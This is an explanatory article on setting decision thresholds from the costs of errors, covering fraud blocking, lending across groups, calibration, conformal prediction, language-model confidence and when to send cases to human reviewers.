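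Doctors disagree in this way about tamoxifen, a drug that some women take to prevent breast cancer. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts have put the threshold at a cancer risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%, which implies that failing to treat someone who needs it is about 59, 49 or 32 times as bad as treating someone who doesn't. Flores and colleagues compared four models by their average expected cost across that range, and then across every threshold from 0 to 100%. One model, which they had adjusted for decisions near 2%, was the worst of the four over the full range but the best between 1.66% and 3%. A hospital that chose by the full-range average would have rejected the most useful model because of its errors at thresholds outside the range experts recommend.

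That result bears on whether to account for costs during training or afterwards, through the threshold. Elkan recommends training a model on the data as they are and then using the costs to set the threshold. The common alternative is to change the balance of the training data. For example, to make a standard 50% cut-off behave like the bank's 9.1%, a developer would keep only one genuine payment in ten. Elkan found that such rebalancing has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision tree methods. *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* shows that setting the threshold afterwards is the best approach, given enough data, if the model can represent the true probabilities. If it cannot, the best model depends on the costs, and training with them in mind can do better. The adjusted tamoxifen model seems to be such a case.

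### Costs that vary and choices among several actions

Missing a $2,000 fraud costs more than missing a $5 one, although we have so far treated them the same. Probabl's *Cost-sensitive learning to optimize business metrics* works through an example with 284,807 real card transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent. The tutorial assumes that a missed fraud costs the amount of the payment plus €20, a wrongful refusal costs €10, and an accepted genuine payment earns a 2% commission. Elkan's formula then sets the threshold for refusing a payment at a 33% probability of fraud for the smallest payments, 9.1% for a payment of €100 and 2.9% for one of €1,000.

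The tutorial tested several rules on half of the transactions. Accepting everything earned about €216,500, and knowing every fraud in advance would have earned €251,000. The model earned €235,200 with a 50% cut-off, €238,100 with a single cut-off of 3% that the software found by trial, and €237,000 with thresholds that varied by amount. After recalibration, the variable thresholds earned €238,600. Using the model therefore added far more here than choosing its threshold well. The tutorial acknowledges that the small differences among the better rules may be luck, because the test data held only 246 frauds. But they suggest that a correct formula is of limited help when its input probabilities are slightly off.

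With three or more actions, there can be more than one threshold. The organisation calculates the expected cost of each action and chooses the lowest. Suppose untreated ice would cause $100,000 of accidents in a town. Gritting every road costs $25,000 and prevents them all, while gritting only the main roads costs $10,000 and leaves $30,000 of accidents if ice forms. If the probability of ice is *p*, the expected costs in thousands of dollars are 100*p* for doing nothing, 10 + 30*p* for gritting the main roads and 25 for gritting every road. Doing nothing is cheapest when *p* is below 14.3%, gritting the main roads is cheapest between 14.3% and 50%, and gritting every road is cheapest above 50%.

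In medicine, the middle action is often a test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for a doctor who can withhold treatment, order a test or treat without testing. The doctor tests only between the thresholds, where the result could change the decision and is worth the test's risks. Passing a case to a person is a similar middle action, since it takes that person's time and the person can make mistakes.

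These calculations all treat each case separately. If a hospital has ten intensive care beds and thirty patients who would benefit, its threshold for admitting a patient depends on who else is waiting as well as on the costs of errors. The calculations also minimise the average cost, which may not be the only aim. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) simulated a month of hazard warnings and found that limiting unusually large losses required more false alarms than minimising the average loss.

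### Thresholds chosen for accuracy or F1

Developers often ignore the costs of errors and choose the threshold that scores best on a standard measure, such as accuracy, F1 or the Youden index. Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct. F1 combines the proportion of blocked payments that are fraudulent with the proportion of frauds that the bank blocks. It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where FN is the number of false negatives. The Youden index is the proportion of frauds blocked minus the proportion of genuine payments blocked. For the bank, the three measures lead to different rules, none of which is the cheapest.

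| Payments blocked | Cost | Accuracy | F1 | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $26,600 | 98.7% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% group | $17,700 | **99.1%** | **0.49** | 0.34 |
| 20% group and above | **$14,100** | 98.2% | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 5% group and above | $21,300 | 91.0% | 0.20 | **0.77** |
| All | $197,340 | 1.3% | 0.03 | 0 |

Blocking nothing is more accurate than the cheapest rule, although it costs the bank almost twice as much. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, so maximising it means using a threshold of 50%. Flores and colleagues point out that a court that optimised for accuracy would treat wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad. They used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences in 2024. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy.

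F1 is popular for rare events because it ignores the many genuine payments that the bank correctly lets through. But maximizing F1 implies a threshold that doesn't depend on the costs of fraud or wrongful blocks. Blocking one more payment with fraud probability *p* adds, on average, 2*p* to F1's numerator and 1 to its denominator, so F1 rises only if *p* is more than half of F1's current value. Once the bank has blocked the top group, F1 is 0.49 and the threshold is about 25%, so blocking the 20% group would lower F1.

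The Youden index errs in the other direction. Its best cut-off normally lies at the base rate, the share of all cases that are positive, which for the bank is 1.3%. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) applied the index to a model of deaths from heart disease among 4,658 people, 30% of whom died of it within 30 years, and got a cut-off of 30.6%. For a doctor whose own threshold was much higher or lower, using that cut-off was worse than treating everyone or treating no one.

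Anyone who tunes a threshold with scikit-learn can make this mistake without noticing. By default, its tuning tool maximises balanced accuracy, which ranks rules in the same order as the Youden index. With that default, the bank would move from a 50% cut-off that costs $17,700 to a tuned one that costs $21,300. The library's guide recommends choosing a measure that suits the user's purpose, and the tool accepts a cost function.

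### One threshold for groups with different base rates

A threshold that minimises total cost may spread errors unevenly between groups. Suppose a lender loses $1,000 of profit when it refuses someone who would have repaid, and $4,000 when a borrower defaults. It should then refuse a loan when the probability of default is above 20%. Its model gives each applicant a default probability of either 10% or 40%, and these probabilities are calibrated in both of the groups it serves.

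| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants at 10%, accepted | 800 | 400 |
| Applicants at 40%, refused | 200 | 600 |
| Base rate of default | 16% | 28% |
| Good borrowers refused | 120 of 840 (14%) | 360 of 720 (50%) |
| Defaulters given a loan | 80 of 160 (50%) | 40 of 280 (14%) |

The lender treats any two people with the same probability alike, yet it refuses half of the good borrowers in group B and only one in seven in group A. Wang and colleagues list this conflict among their objections to predictive optimization. The conflict also depends on the threshold, as Scantamburlo and colleagues warned. At a threshold of 50%, the lender would accept everyone, and the difference between the groups would disappear.

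People who defend a single threshold object that a higher one for group B would make the lender accept someone with a 40% risk and refuse a person from group A with the same risk, solely because of their groups. Where race or sex defines the groups, anti-discrimination law may forbid this. It would also be expensive. To bring group B's false positive rate down to 14%, the lender would have to accept about 429 of the 600 riskier applicants. About 257 of them would repay and 171 would default, for an expected loss of $429,000. The share of group B's defaulters who receive loans would also rise from 14% to 76%, compared with 50% in group A, so the gap in that error rate would reverse.

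One argument for different thresholds is that a good borrower in group B faces a one-in-two chance of refusal through no fault of her own, because the lender cannot tell her from riskier applicants in her group. The difference in base rates may also result from past discrimination, for instance if earlier lenders caused more defaults by charging her group higher interest. A single threshold would then perpetuate that injustice. Someone who accepts the expected-cost rule can also argue for different thresholds by disputing the costs. If people in group B have no other lender, a wrongful refusal harms them more, so the rule sets a higher threshold for them.

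The threshold depends on whose losses the lender counts. The 20% figure includes only the lender's own. If a wrongful refusal also costs the applicant $2,000, the threshold rises to 3,000/7,000, or 43%, and the lender should accept every applicant in both groups. Counting the harm that a default does to the borrower would lower it again. It makes sense to settle these costs before debating separate thresholds for the two groups, because a gap in their error rates may come from a cost that the lender has left out for everyone.

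Separate thresholds are also a poor remedy for bad labels. If the records exaggerate one group's risk, as arrest records may, the probabilities are wrong and the developer should correct them. If the probabilities are right but coarse, better information can reduce the gap without treating equal risks differently. Suppose new records let the lender divide group B's 600 riskier applicants into 240 with a 10% risk and 360 with a 60% risk. At the original 20% threshold, the lender would refuse 20% of the group's good borrowers instead of 50%, and its errors in that group would cost $400,000 instead of $520,000.

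## Making the probabilities reliable near the threshold

An organisation that derives its threshold from costs still needs the model's probabilities to be accurate, at least near that threshold. Suppose the bank's model gives a 10% probability of fraud to the 800 payments whose true fraud rate is 5%. Since 10% is above the 9.1% threshold, the bank blocks them all. Stopping 40 more frauds saves $8,000, but turning away 760 more genuine customers costs $15,200, so the bank's total cost rises from $14,100 to $21,300. The four groups are still in the right order, so the AUC, which measures only ranking, is unaffected by the mistake.

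### Checking calibration

The usual check is a reliability diagram. The bank sorts past payments into bins by their stated probability, then plots each bin's average probability against the share of its payments that were fraudulent. If the model is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Here the point for the 800 payments would lie below the diagonal, because their average stated probability was 10% but only 5% were fraudulent.

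Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between the two figures, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |average probability in bin b − observed frequency in bin b|

Proper scoring rules don't need bins, and they give forecasters the best expected score for reporting the probability they believe. The best known is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the predicted probability of fraud and *y* is 1 for a fraud and 0 for a genuine payment. Lower scores are better. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) prefer the Brier score to ECE because ECE changes with the choice of bins.

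Neither measure is a reliable guide to what a calibration error costs the bank.

| Stated probabilities | ECE (percentage points) | Brier score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0 | 0.00845 | $14,100 |
| 10% for the 5% group | 0.40 | 0.00865 | **$21,300** |
| 1.2% for the 0.2% group | **0.90** | 0.00854 | $14,100 |
| 60% for the 90% group | 0.15 | **0.00890** | $14,100 |

The errors in the last two rows cost nothing because the stated and true probabilities are on the same side of the threshold. Yet one of these rows has the worst ECE and the other has the worst Brier score. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) criticises ECE for this reason and proposes measuring the payoff that a decision-maker loses through miscalibration. For the bank, that loss is $7,200. A software supplier that doesn't know its customers' costs can use the paper's other measure, the largest such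 loss across all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1.

Wide bins can also hide the error. If the first bin covers stated probabilities up to and including 10%, it contains 9,800 payments with an average stated probability of 1.0% and a fraud rate of 0.6%. On a chart that runs to 100%, the bin's point appears to lie on the diagonal, so the bank should look separately at payments with stated probabilities close to 9.1%.

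The bank also needs to know the outcomes of enough payments near the threshold, so it has to let through a random sample of those it would normally block. If 5 of 100 sampled payments turn out to be fraudulent, a 95% confidence interval for the true fraud rate runs from about 2% to 11%, which includes the threshold. If 10 of 200 do, the interval runs from 2.7% to 9.0%, which just excludes it. If the model's 10% estimate is correct, letting 200 payments through would cost only $400 more than blocking them. If the true rate is 8%, the bank would need a sample of about 2,400 to tell which side of the threshold it is on, but the wrong decision would cost only $2.40 per payment.

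### Three ways to recalibrate

Recalibration keeps the model and adds a simple formula that converts its scores into more reliable probabilities. The developer fits the formula on cases the model did not train on, because a model usually performs better on its training data than on new cases.

Logistic scaling, also called Platt scaling, uses a curve with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* × *s* + *b*))

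Here *s* is the score, often the logarithm of the model's odds. The method has only two numbers to estimate, so it works with few cases. It suits errors that affect all scores in the same way. For example, if a developer trains a model on all the frauds but only one genuine payment in ten, the model's odds of fraud will be about ten times too high for every payment. A payment with a true fraud probability of 5% will get a predicted probability of about 34%. Subtracting the logarithm of 10 from every score corrects this. But the curve can't correct the bank's 5% group without also changing the other three.

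Isotonic regression could do that. It fits a series of steps that never go down as the score rises, and sets each step to the fraud rate among the payments it covers. With enough data, it would return 0.2%, 5%, 20% and 90%. Its flexibility is a drawback when data are scarce, because a step based on twenty payments mostly reflects luck. The method also assumes that a higher score never means a lower risk. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) shows that when this is true, moving the threshold removes the loss from miscalibration just as well. The bank could leave the 10% uncorrected and block only above 15%. That is enough for one decision, but the probabilities would still be wrong for anyone else who used them.

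Temperature scaling is for neural networks, which typically calculate a number for each possible class and then convert these numbers into probabilities. The developer divides the numbers by a constant *T* before the conversion. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) explains that *T* usually comes out above 1, because such networks are commonly overconfident and a larger *T* evens out the probabilities. With two classes and a *T* of 2, a probability of 90% becomes 75%. The most probable class stays the same, so accuracy does too. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found temperature scaling the simplest and fastest of the methods it tested, and often the most effective. The method would be a poor choice for the bank, since the *T* that turns 10% into 5% would also turn a correct 20% into 13.5%.

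No method of this kind can separate cases with the same score. If the 800 payments consist of 600 with a 1% fraud rate and 200 with a 17% rate, a probability of 5% is calibrated for the group as a whole, but the bank would save $3,480 by blocking the 200. The bank needs more information to tell the two sets of payments apart, like the lender with its riskier applicants.

Recalibration also relies on the future resembling the past. If criminals start to imitate the payments in the 5% group and its fraud rate rises to 12%, the corrected model will still give 5%, and the bank will lose $5,120 by letting these payments through. The bank can correct the probabilities by adding a constant to the log-odds if the overall amount of fraud has changed but frauds and genuine payments each look as they did before. If criminals have changed their methods, even the model's ranking of payments may be wrong,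 so the bank needs fresh outcomes and has to keep checking the model against them.

*Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) addresses where to set the threshold when some error remains in the probabilities. If errors in both directions balance out among payments with the same score, the expected costs and the threshold stay the same. A more cautious bank might assume that any probability could be two points too high or too low and compare the worst cases. Letting a payment through could then cost 200 × (*p* + 0.02) and blocking it 20 × (1 − *p* + 0.02). These costs are equal at 7.5%. The threshold falls to this level because a missed fraud costs more than a wrongful block.

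### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers and guarantees how often such sets will contain the right one. It works with any model, including a badly calibrated one. Suppose a model assigns probabilities to four readings of a chest X-ray (normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 and lung opacity), and a hospital wants sets that contain the true reading 90% of the time.

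1. The hospital takes 99 X-rays with known diagnoses that the model did not train on. It gives each an error score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true diagnosis.
2. It sorts these scores and takes the 90th smallest. Say it is 0.85.
3. For a new patient, it includes every diagnosis whose error score would be 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

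If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, the error score of his true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that the order in which cases arrive carries no information. Conformal methods are no safer than recalibration when the population changes, because the change breaks this condition.

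The 90% is an average over all patients. If the sets contain the true diagnosis for 95% of adults but only 45% of children, and one patient in ten is a child, the average is still 90%. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, note that no method can give a full guarantee for each individual case from a finite sample without further assumptions. The hospital can get a guarantee for groups chosen in advance, but it needs enough past cases from each group. Averages are especially weak for rare events. If fewer than 5% of payments are fraudulent, the bank could meet a 95% guarantee by calling every payment genuine.

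Conformal risk control extends the method to other kinds of loss, as long as the loss has a maximum and never rises as the system becomes more cautious. Suppose the bank wants missed frauds to average no more than 0.6% of payments. It takes 10,000 past payments with known outcomes, counts the frauds that a given threshold would miss, adds one in case the next payment is also a missed fraud, and divides by 10,001. If it blocks only the top group, it gets 89/10,001, or 0.89%. If it also blocks the 20% group, it gets 59/10,001, or 0.59%, so it stops there. The guarantee again holds on average across payments, and it doesn't cover wrongful blocks, which the bank has to weigh when it chooses the limit.

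Kiyani and colleagues mainly study how to act on a prediction set. Their decision-maker is risk-averse and wants the highest benefit he can count on with a chosen probability, such as 90%, even if another action is better on average. They prove that someone who knows only the set should pick the action with the best worst case among the answers in it. In their scoring of the X-ray decision, antibiotics are worth 10 points if the patient has pneumonia and 3 if he has COVID-19, while further tests are worth 7 and 8. If a patient has a 75% chance of pneumonia, 17% of COVID-19, 5% of lung opacity and 3% of a normal result, antibiotics have the higher expected value, 8.3 against 7.2. But the set from the procedure above contains both pneumonia and COVID-19, so the worst case is 3 for antibiotics and 7 for tests, and a risk-averse doctor orders the tests.

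Kiyani and colleagues also prove that a well-designed set is as good for this purpose as the full probabilities, and they show how to build such sets from any model. On a public collection of X-rays, maximising expected value led to "no action" for more than 60% of the COVID-19 patients. Their method reduced this to below 10% and lowered the average value of decisions by less than 5%.

The improvement may partly reflect the scoring, which the researchers built with AI assistance. A missed COVID-19 case scores 0, only 3 points less than giving that patient antibiotics. For a patient who is either healthy or has COVID-19, this makes "no action" the better choice on average until the chance of COVID-19 reaches 43%. If a missed case scored −90, the same expected-value rule would order tests once that chance passed about 6%. A hospital that finds the 60% shocking should therefore check its scores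 before it gives up on expected value. Risk aversion makes more sense when the hospital wants to limit how often things go badly as well as get a good average score.

This guarantee also holds only on average, so failures could be concentrated among the patients the method sends home. Kiyani and colleagues left guarantees for each action to later work, and *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) addresses them.

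### How confident is a language model?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can answer questions that no dedicated predictive model covers. Before an organisation lets one answer on its own, it needs to estimate how likely the answer is to be right. It can ask the model to state a probability, ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree, or use the probabilities the model calculates as it produces text.

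A model's stated confidence is the easiest estimate to obtain, but on average it is too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, while 79% of their answers were correct. The models were most overconfident on hard tasks and were underconfident on easy ones. When guessing a person's age at death to within a year, they put their chance of being right at 34.2% on average, when it was actually 9.6%.

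Newer models do better on some tests. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103, close to the single human volunteer's 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence. The Brier score rewards correct answers as well as calibration, so the leaders' results do not come from calibration alone.

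The result was much worse in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. The researchers excluded 13, mostly because they were already solved or badly stated. For the other 87, the average stated probability was 61.7%, but the model settled only 9, or 10.3%. Some of this gap was predictable, because choosing problems for their high estimates tends to select inflated ones. The model still settled a larger share of the conjectures it rated highest, with 4 of the 17 given 75% or more, compared with 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use the model's probabilities to decide what to try first, but not to judge whether an attempt is likely to succeed.

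A model can repeat the same mistake, so agreement among its repeated answers can overstate how likely they are to be right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed runs in which graduate students put each question to a model 50 times. On a set of hard science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The students wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model version, but a smaller run with a recorded version showed similar overconfidence.

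GPT-4.1 answered these questions without the long reasoning that many newer models do first. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched such reasoning on and off in two sizes of the open model Qwen3. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%. Reasoning also made errors rarer, so agreement still had some use, but the remaining errors were harder to spot by asking again.

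Token probabilities are the probabilities a language model calculates for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) as it produces text. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that after their initial training on text, models were well calibrated about the meaning of their answers if they answered immediately. The later training that turns them into assistants could disrupt this calibration, and so could reasoning before answering mathematics questions. Althoubi found that in the smaller Qwen3 model, a higher token probability went with correct answers when reasoning was off but with wrong answers when it was on. Many commercial services do not provide these probabilities.

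Token probabilities can be useful. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the temperature-scaled probabilities of GPT-4o, an older model, predicted both its errors and when it would decline to answer. The model was as likely to answer as to decline when its confidence was about 77%, although nobody had given it a threshold. A company that uses such a model without specifying a threshold therefore accepts one that isn't based on the company's own costs.

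Researchers disagree about which signal is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the ranking can depend on how they measure it, even when the answers are the same. It is therefore best to treat all three signals as scores. An organisation can have people mark a sample of answers to its own questions and use the results to recalibrate the scores, as it would for any other model. It should repeat this if it changes the model, the prompt or the reasoning setting.

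### Penalising wrong answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame part of the overconfidence on the way developers test language models. Of the ten popular tests they reviewed, nine mark answers simply as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Under that marking, even a wild guess is better than admitting ignorance. They propose giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer, and stating *t* in the instructions. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

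*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 for a *t* of 50%, 3 for 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 for 90%. Doctors use the same exchange rate in net benefit, with answering as the act and a wrong answer as the false positive. An organisation can derive *t* from its own costs. If a correct answer from the bank's chatbot saves $5 of staff time and a wrong one costs $45 to put right, the chatbot should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

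Kalai and colleagues call a model "behaviorally calibrated" if it follows this rule at every *t*. An auditor can test this by comparing the model's rates of right and wrong answers at different values of *t*, without asking the model for a probability. They suggest that a single model may be best at every value of *t* if the instructions state *t*. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), earlier attempts to train such a model ran into difficulty. One group found that varying *t* across its full range made training too noisy for the model to learn a consistent strategy. The 2026 paper proposes its own way to train one model for all values.

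*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a rescaled version of the same scoring and points out its main limit: it gives a model a reason to abstain but doesn't help it judge how likely it is to be right. In the mathematics experiment, for example, the model gave every conjecture at least a 50% chance, so with *t* at 50% the rule would never have favoured "I don't know". If each of the 78 failures had counted as a wrong answer, the model would have scored −69, whereas declining all 87 would have scored 0.

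## Choosing which cases go to a person

When a system returns "I don't know", someone else has to decide the case. At the bank, that person is an analyst. The expected cost of sending a payment to the analyst is the price of the review plus the expected loss from the analyst's mistakes. The bank should do so only when this cost is lower than that of either automatic action.

### Rejecting, asking and acting

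An early version of this rule appears in C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). The paper analyses machines that recognise patterns, such as printed characters, and have a "reject option", which lets them leave a pattern unclassified for other handling. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs *d*. If the machine's most likely answer has probability *q*, giving that answer has an expected cost of 1 − *q*, so the machine should reject whenever *q* is below 1 − *d*. For example, if a misread postcode costs a postal service $1 and a clerk can read it for 10 cents, the machine should sort only the letters for which its most likely reading has a probability of at least 90%.

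With two possible answers, Chow's rule gives a review band of probabilities from *d* to 1 − *d*. The band is symmetrical around 50% because both kinds of error carry the same penalty. If the penalty for a rejection is at least half the penalty for an error, there is no band, because the more likely answer is wrong at most half the time.

Eric Horvitz applied similar reasoning to software assistants in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His example was LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could do nothing, ask, or open the calendar. Suppose an unwanted calendar window wastes 20 seconds, opening the calendar by hand takes 10, and answering a question takes 4. Asking is better than doing nothing when 10*p* is more than 4, and better than acting when 20 × (1 − *p*) is more than 4. The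 program should therefore do nothing below 40%, ask between 40% and 80%, and act above 80%. If the user is busy and a question takes 8 seconds, asking is never the best choice, and the program should act above 67%.

LookOut's user knows whether he wants a meeting, so the only drawback of asking him is the interruption. The bank's analyst has to judge whether a stranger's card is being used by someone else, and will sometimes be wrong, so the bank needs to include the analyst's error rates in the calculation.

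### The bank's review band

If the analyst never makes a mistake, a review costs $4 whatever the payment. Letting a payment through has an expected cost of $200*p*, which is more than $4 when *p* is above 2%. Blocking it has an expected cost of $20 × (1 − *p*), which is more than $4 when *p* is below 80%. The review band therefore runs from 2% to 80% and contains the 5% and 20% groups. The bank pays $3,800 for 950 reviews, $3,600 for the 18 frauds in the lowest group and $100 for the 5 wrongful blocks in the highest. The total is $7,500, compared with $14,100 without an analyst.

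For a fallible analyst, let *r* be the price of a review, *m* the share of frauds the analyst misses and *f* the share of genuine payments the analyst wrongly blocks. The expected cost of passing a payment to the analyst is

*r* + *m* × *p* × C_FN + *f* × (1 − *p*) × C_FP

Setting this equal to the cost of letting the payment through gives the lower threshold, and setting it equal to the cost of blocking gives the upper one:

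lower threshold = (*r* + *f* × C_FP) / ((1 − *m*) × C_FN + *f* × C_FP)

upper threshold = ((1 − *f*) × C_FP − *r*) / ((1 − *f*) × C_FP + *m* × C_FN)

An analyst who catches 80% of frauds and wrongly blocks 5% of genuine payments has an *m* of 0.2 and an *f* of 0.05. The lower threshold is then 5/161, or 3.1%, and the upper one is 15/59, or 25.4%. The upper threshold has fallen from 80% because the analyst may now release a fraud that the system would have stopped. If the analyst catches only 30% of frauds, the band narrows to 8.2–9.4%, and none of the bank's payments fall inside it.

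| Analyst | Review band | Payments reviewed | Frauds missed | Wrongful blocks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 58 | 125 | $14,100 |
| Perfect | 2% to 80% | 950 | 18 | 5 | **$7,500** |
| Catches 80%, wrongly blocks 5% | 3.1% to 25.4% | 950 | 32 | 49 | $11,180 |
| Catches 30%, wrongly blocks 5% | 8.2% to 9.4% | 950, all outside the band | 67 | 49 | $18,180 |

In the last row, the bank sends the weak analyst the same two groups anyway and pays $4,080 more than it would with no reviewers. Part of the loss comes from the 20% group, where the system would have blocked all 30 frauds and the analyst lets 21 through.

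A review is worth most at the action threshold of 9.1%, where the two automatic actions cost the same, about $18.18. If a review doesn't pay there, it doesn't pay anywhere. At that point the analyst's mistakes cost (*m* + *f*) × $18.18, so a review band exists only if

*r* < $18.18 × (1 − *m* − *f*)

The expression in brackets is the share of frauds the analyst catches minus the share of genuine payments the analyst wrongly blocks. If a review costs $4, this difference must be at least 22 percentage points for reviews to be worthwhile for this bank. An analyst who wrongly blocks 5% of genuine payments must therefore catch at least 27% of frauds.

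The bank's actual groups require a higher catch rate. Reviewing the 5% group saves money if the analyst catches more than 49.5% of frauds, but reviewing the 20% group saves money only above 72%. In the 5% group, every fraud the analyst catches is one the system would have missed. In the 20% group, which the system blocks, the analyst can improve on the system only by releasing genuine payments, and each fraud released by mistake cancels the savings from releasing ten genuine ones. If the analyst catches 60% of frauds, the bank should send the analyst the 5% group, keep blocking the 20% group, and expect to pay $13,260.

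The savings from review are also small. After the $4 fee, the 80% analyst saves $3.05 per review in the 5% group and $3.20 in the 20% group. If the delay at the till costs the bank more than about $3 per payment in lost goodwill, reviewing either group loses money.

### When there are more cases than reviewers

The band applies when the bank can buy as many reviews as it wants. Suppose instead that the analyst who catches 80% of frauds has time for only 500 of the 950 payments in the band. The bank should then calculate how much each review would save compared with the best automatic action, and start with the reviews that would save the most.

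| Group | Best automatic action and its cost | Cost with a review | Saving per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Let through, $0.40 | $5.08 | −$4.68 |
| 5% | Let through, $10.00 | $6.95 | $3.05 |
| 20% | Block, $16.00 | $12.80 | **$3.20** |
| 90% | Block, $2.00 | $40.10 | −$38.10 |

The analyst reviews all 150 payments in the 20% group and 350 from the 5% group, and the bank's total cost falls to about $12,550. The other 450 payments in the 5% group go through without a review. Each further review would save the bank $3.05 after its $4 fee, so the bank should be willing to pay up to $7.05 for one, perhaps as overtime.

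Many queues start with the highest-scoring payments, which look the worst. Here that order would bring the bank's total cost to $14,610, more than it pays with no analyst. The analyst would begin with the 50 payments in the 90% group, release 9 of the 45 frauds among them, and then have time for only 300 payments from the 5% group.

Ranking by saving matters even more when payment amounts differ. If a missed fraud costs the full payment, reviewing a $2,000 payment with a 1% probability of fraud saves about $10.80, more than three times as much as reviewing a $200 payment at 20%. If reviews take different amounts of time, the bank should rank them by saving per minute.

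Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, study how to choose the two thresholds under a fixed review budget. If the aim is to maximize correct decisions and the reviewer is perfect, reviewing a case with probability *p* is worth min(*p*, 1 − *p*), the chance that the system would have been wrong. The best policy is then to review the cases closest to 50%. This is Chow's symmetrical band again, and it depends on both errors being equally bad. Under this policy, the bank would review the same 500 payments as with the queue sorted by score, and pay the same $14,610.

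In their simulations of 10,000 cases each, most scores lie near 0 or 1, as they do in the matching system the researchers' company runs, so widening the band soon adds reviews that change little. Extra reviews also become less valuable at the bank, where a perfect analyst's first 150 reviews save $12 each, the next 800 save $6 each, and any others lose money. They also find that the upper threshold hardly affects performance. This result needs care because the measure they use there counts only the positive cases found, so a bank that blocked every payment would get a perfect score.

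### Learning where the person does better

So far the bank has used one error rate for the analyst across all payments, but real analysts are better at some cases than others. Suppose half of the payments in the 5% group come from abroad, and the analyst can see whether the customer has recently bought a plane ticket. The analyst catches 95% of the frauds among the foreign payments and 65% among the rest, which still averages 80%. A review now saves $4.55 on a foreign payment and $1.55 on a domestic one. With 500 reviews, the bank should use them on all 400 foreign payments and 100 payments from the 20% group, which lowers the total from $12,550 to $11,960 without any improvement in the model or the analyst.

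"Learning to defer" is a family of machine learning methods that find such differences in the data. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel train a model to decide or defer while taking account of the person who will receive the deferred cases. Let *h*(*x*) be the model's answer to case *x*, *m* the person's answer, *y* the correct one, and *r*(*x*) the deferral rule, equal to 1 if the system defers and 0 if it decides. Training minimises the average of

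(1 − *r*(*x*)) × loss(*h*(*x*), *y*) + *r*(*x*) × (loss(*m*, *y*) + *c*)

where *c* is the cost of a review. The formula charges the system for its own mistakes on the cases it keeps and for the person's mistakes on the cases it passes on. Chow's rule is the special case in which every deferred case costs the same, as if the person were equally good at all of them.

Training both parts together can produce a model that is worse on its own but better when combined with a person. Suppose half of a hospital's X-rays show chests and half show wrists. The radiologist has time to read half of them, and reads 95% of chests and 70% of wrists correctly. A model trained in the usual way gets 80% of each right, so if the radiologist takes the chests, 87.5% of all readings will be correct. If the developer instead gives chests less weight in training, the model might get 60% of chests and 90% of wrists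 right. Its accuracy alone would drop to 75%, but with the radiologist reading the chests, the total would rise to 92.5%. This gain isn't possible if the same images are hard for both the radiologist and the model.

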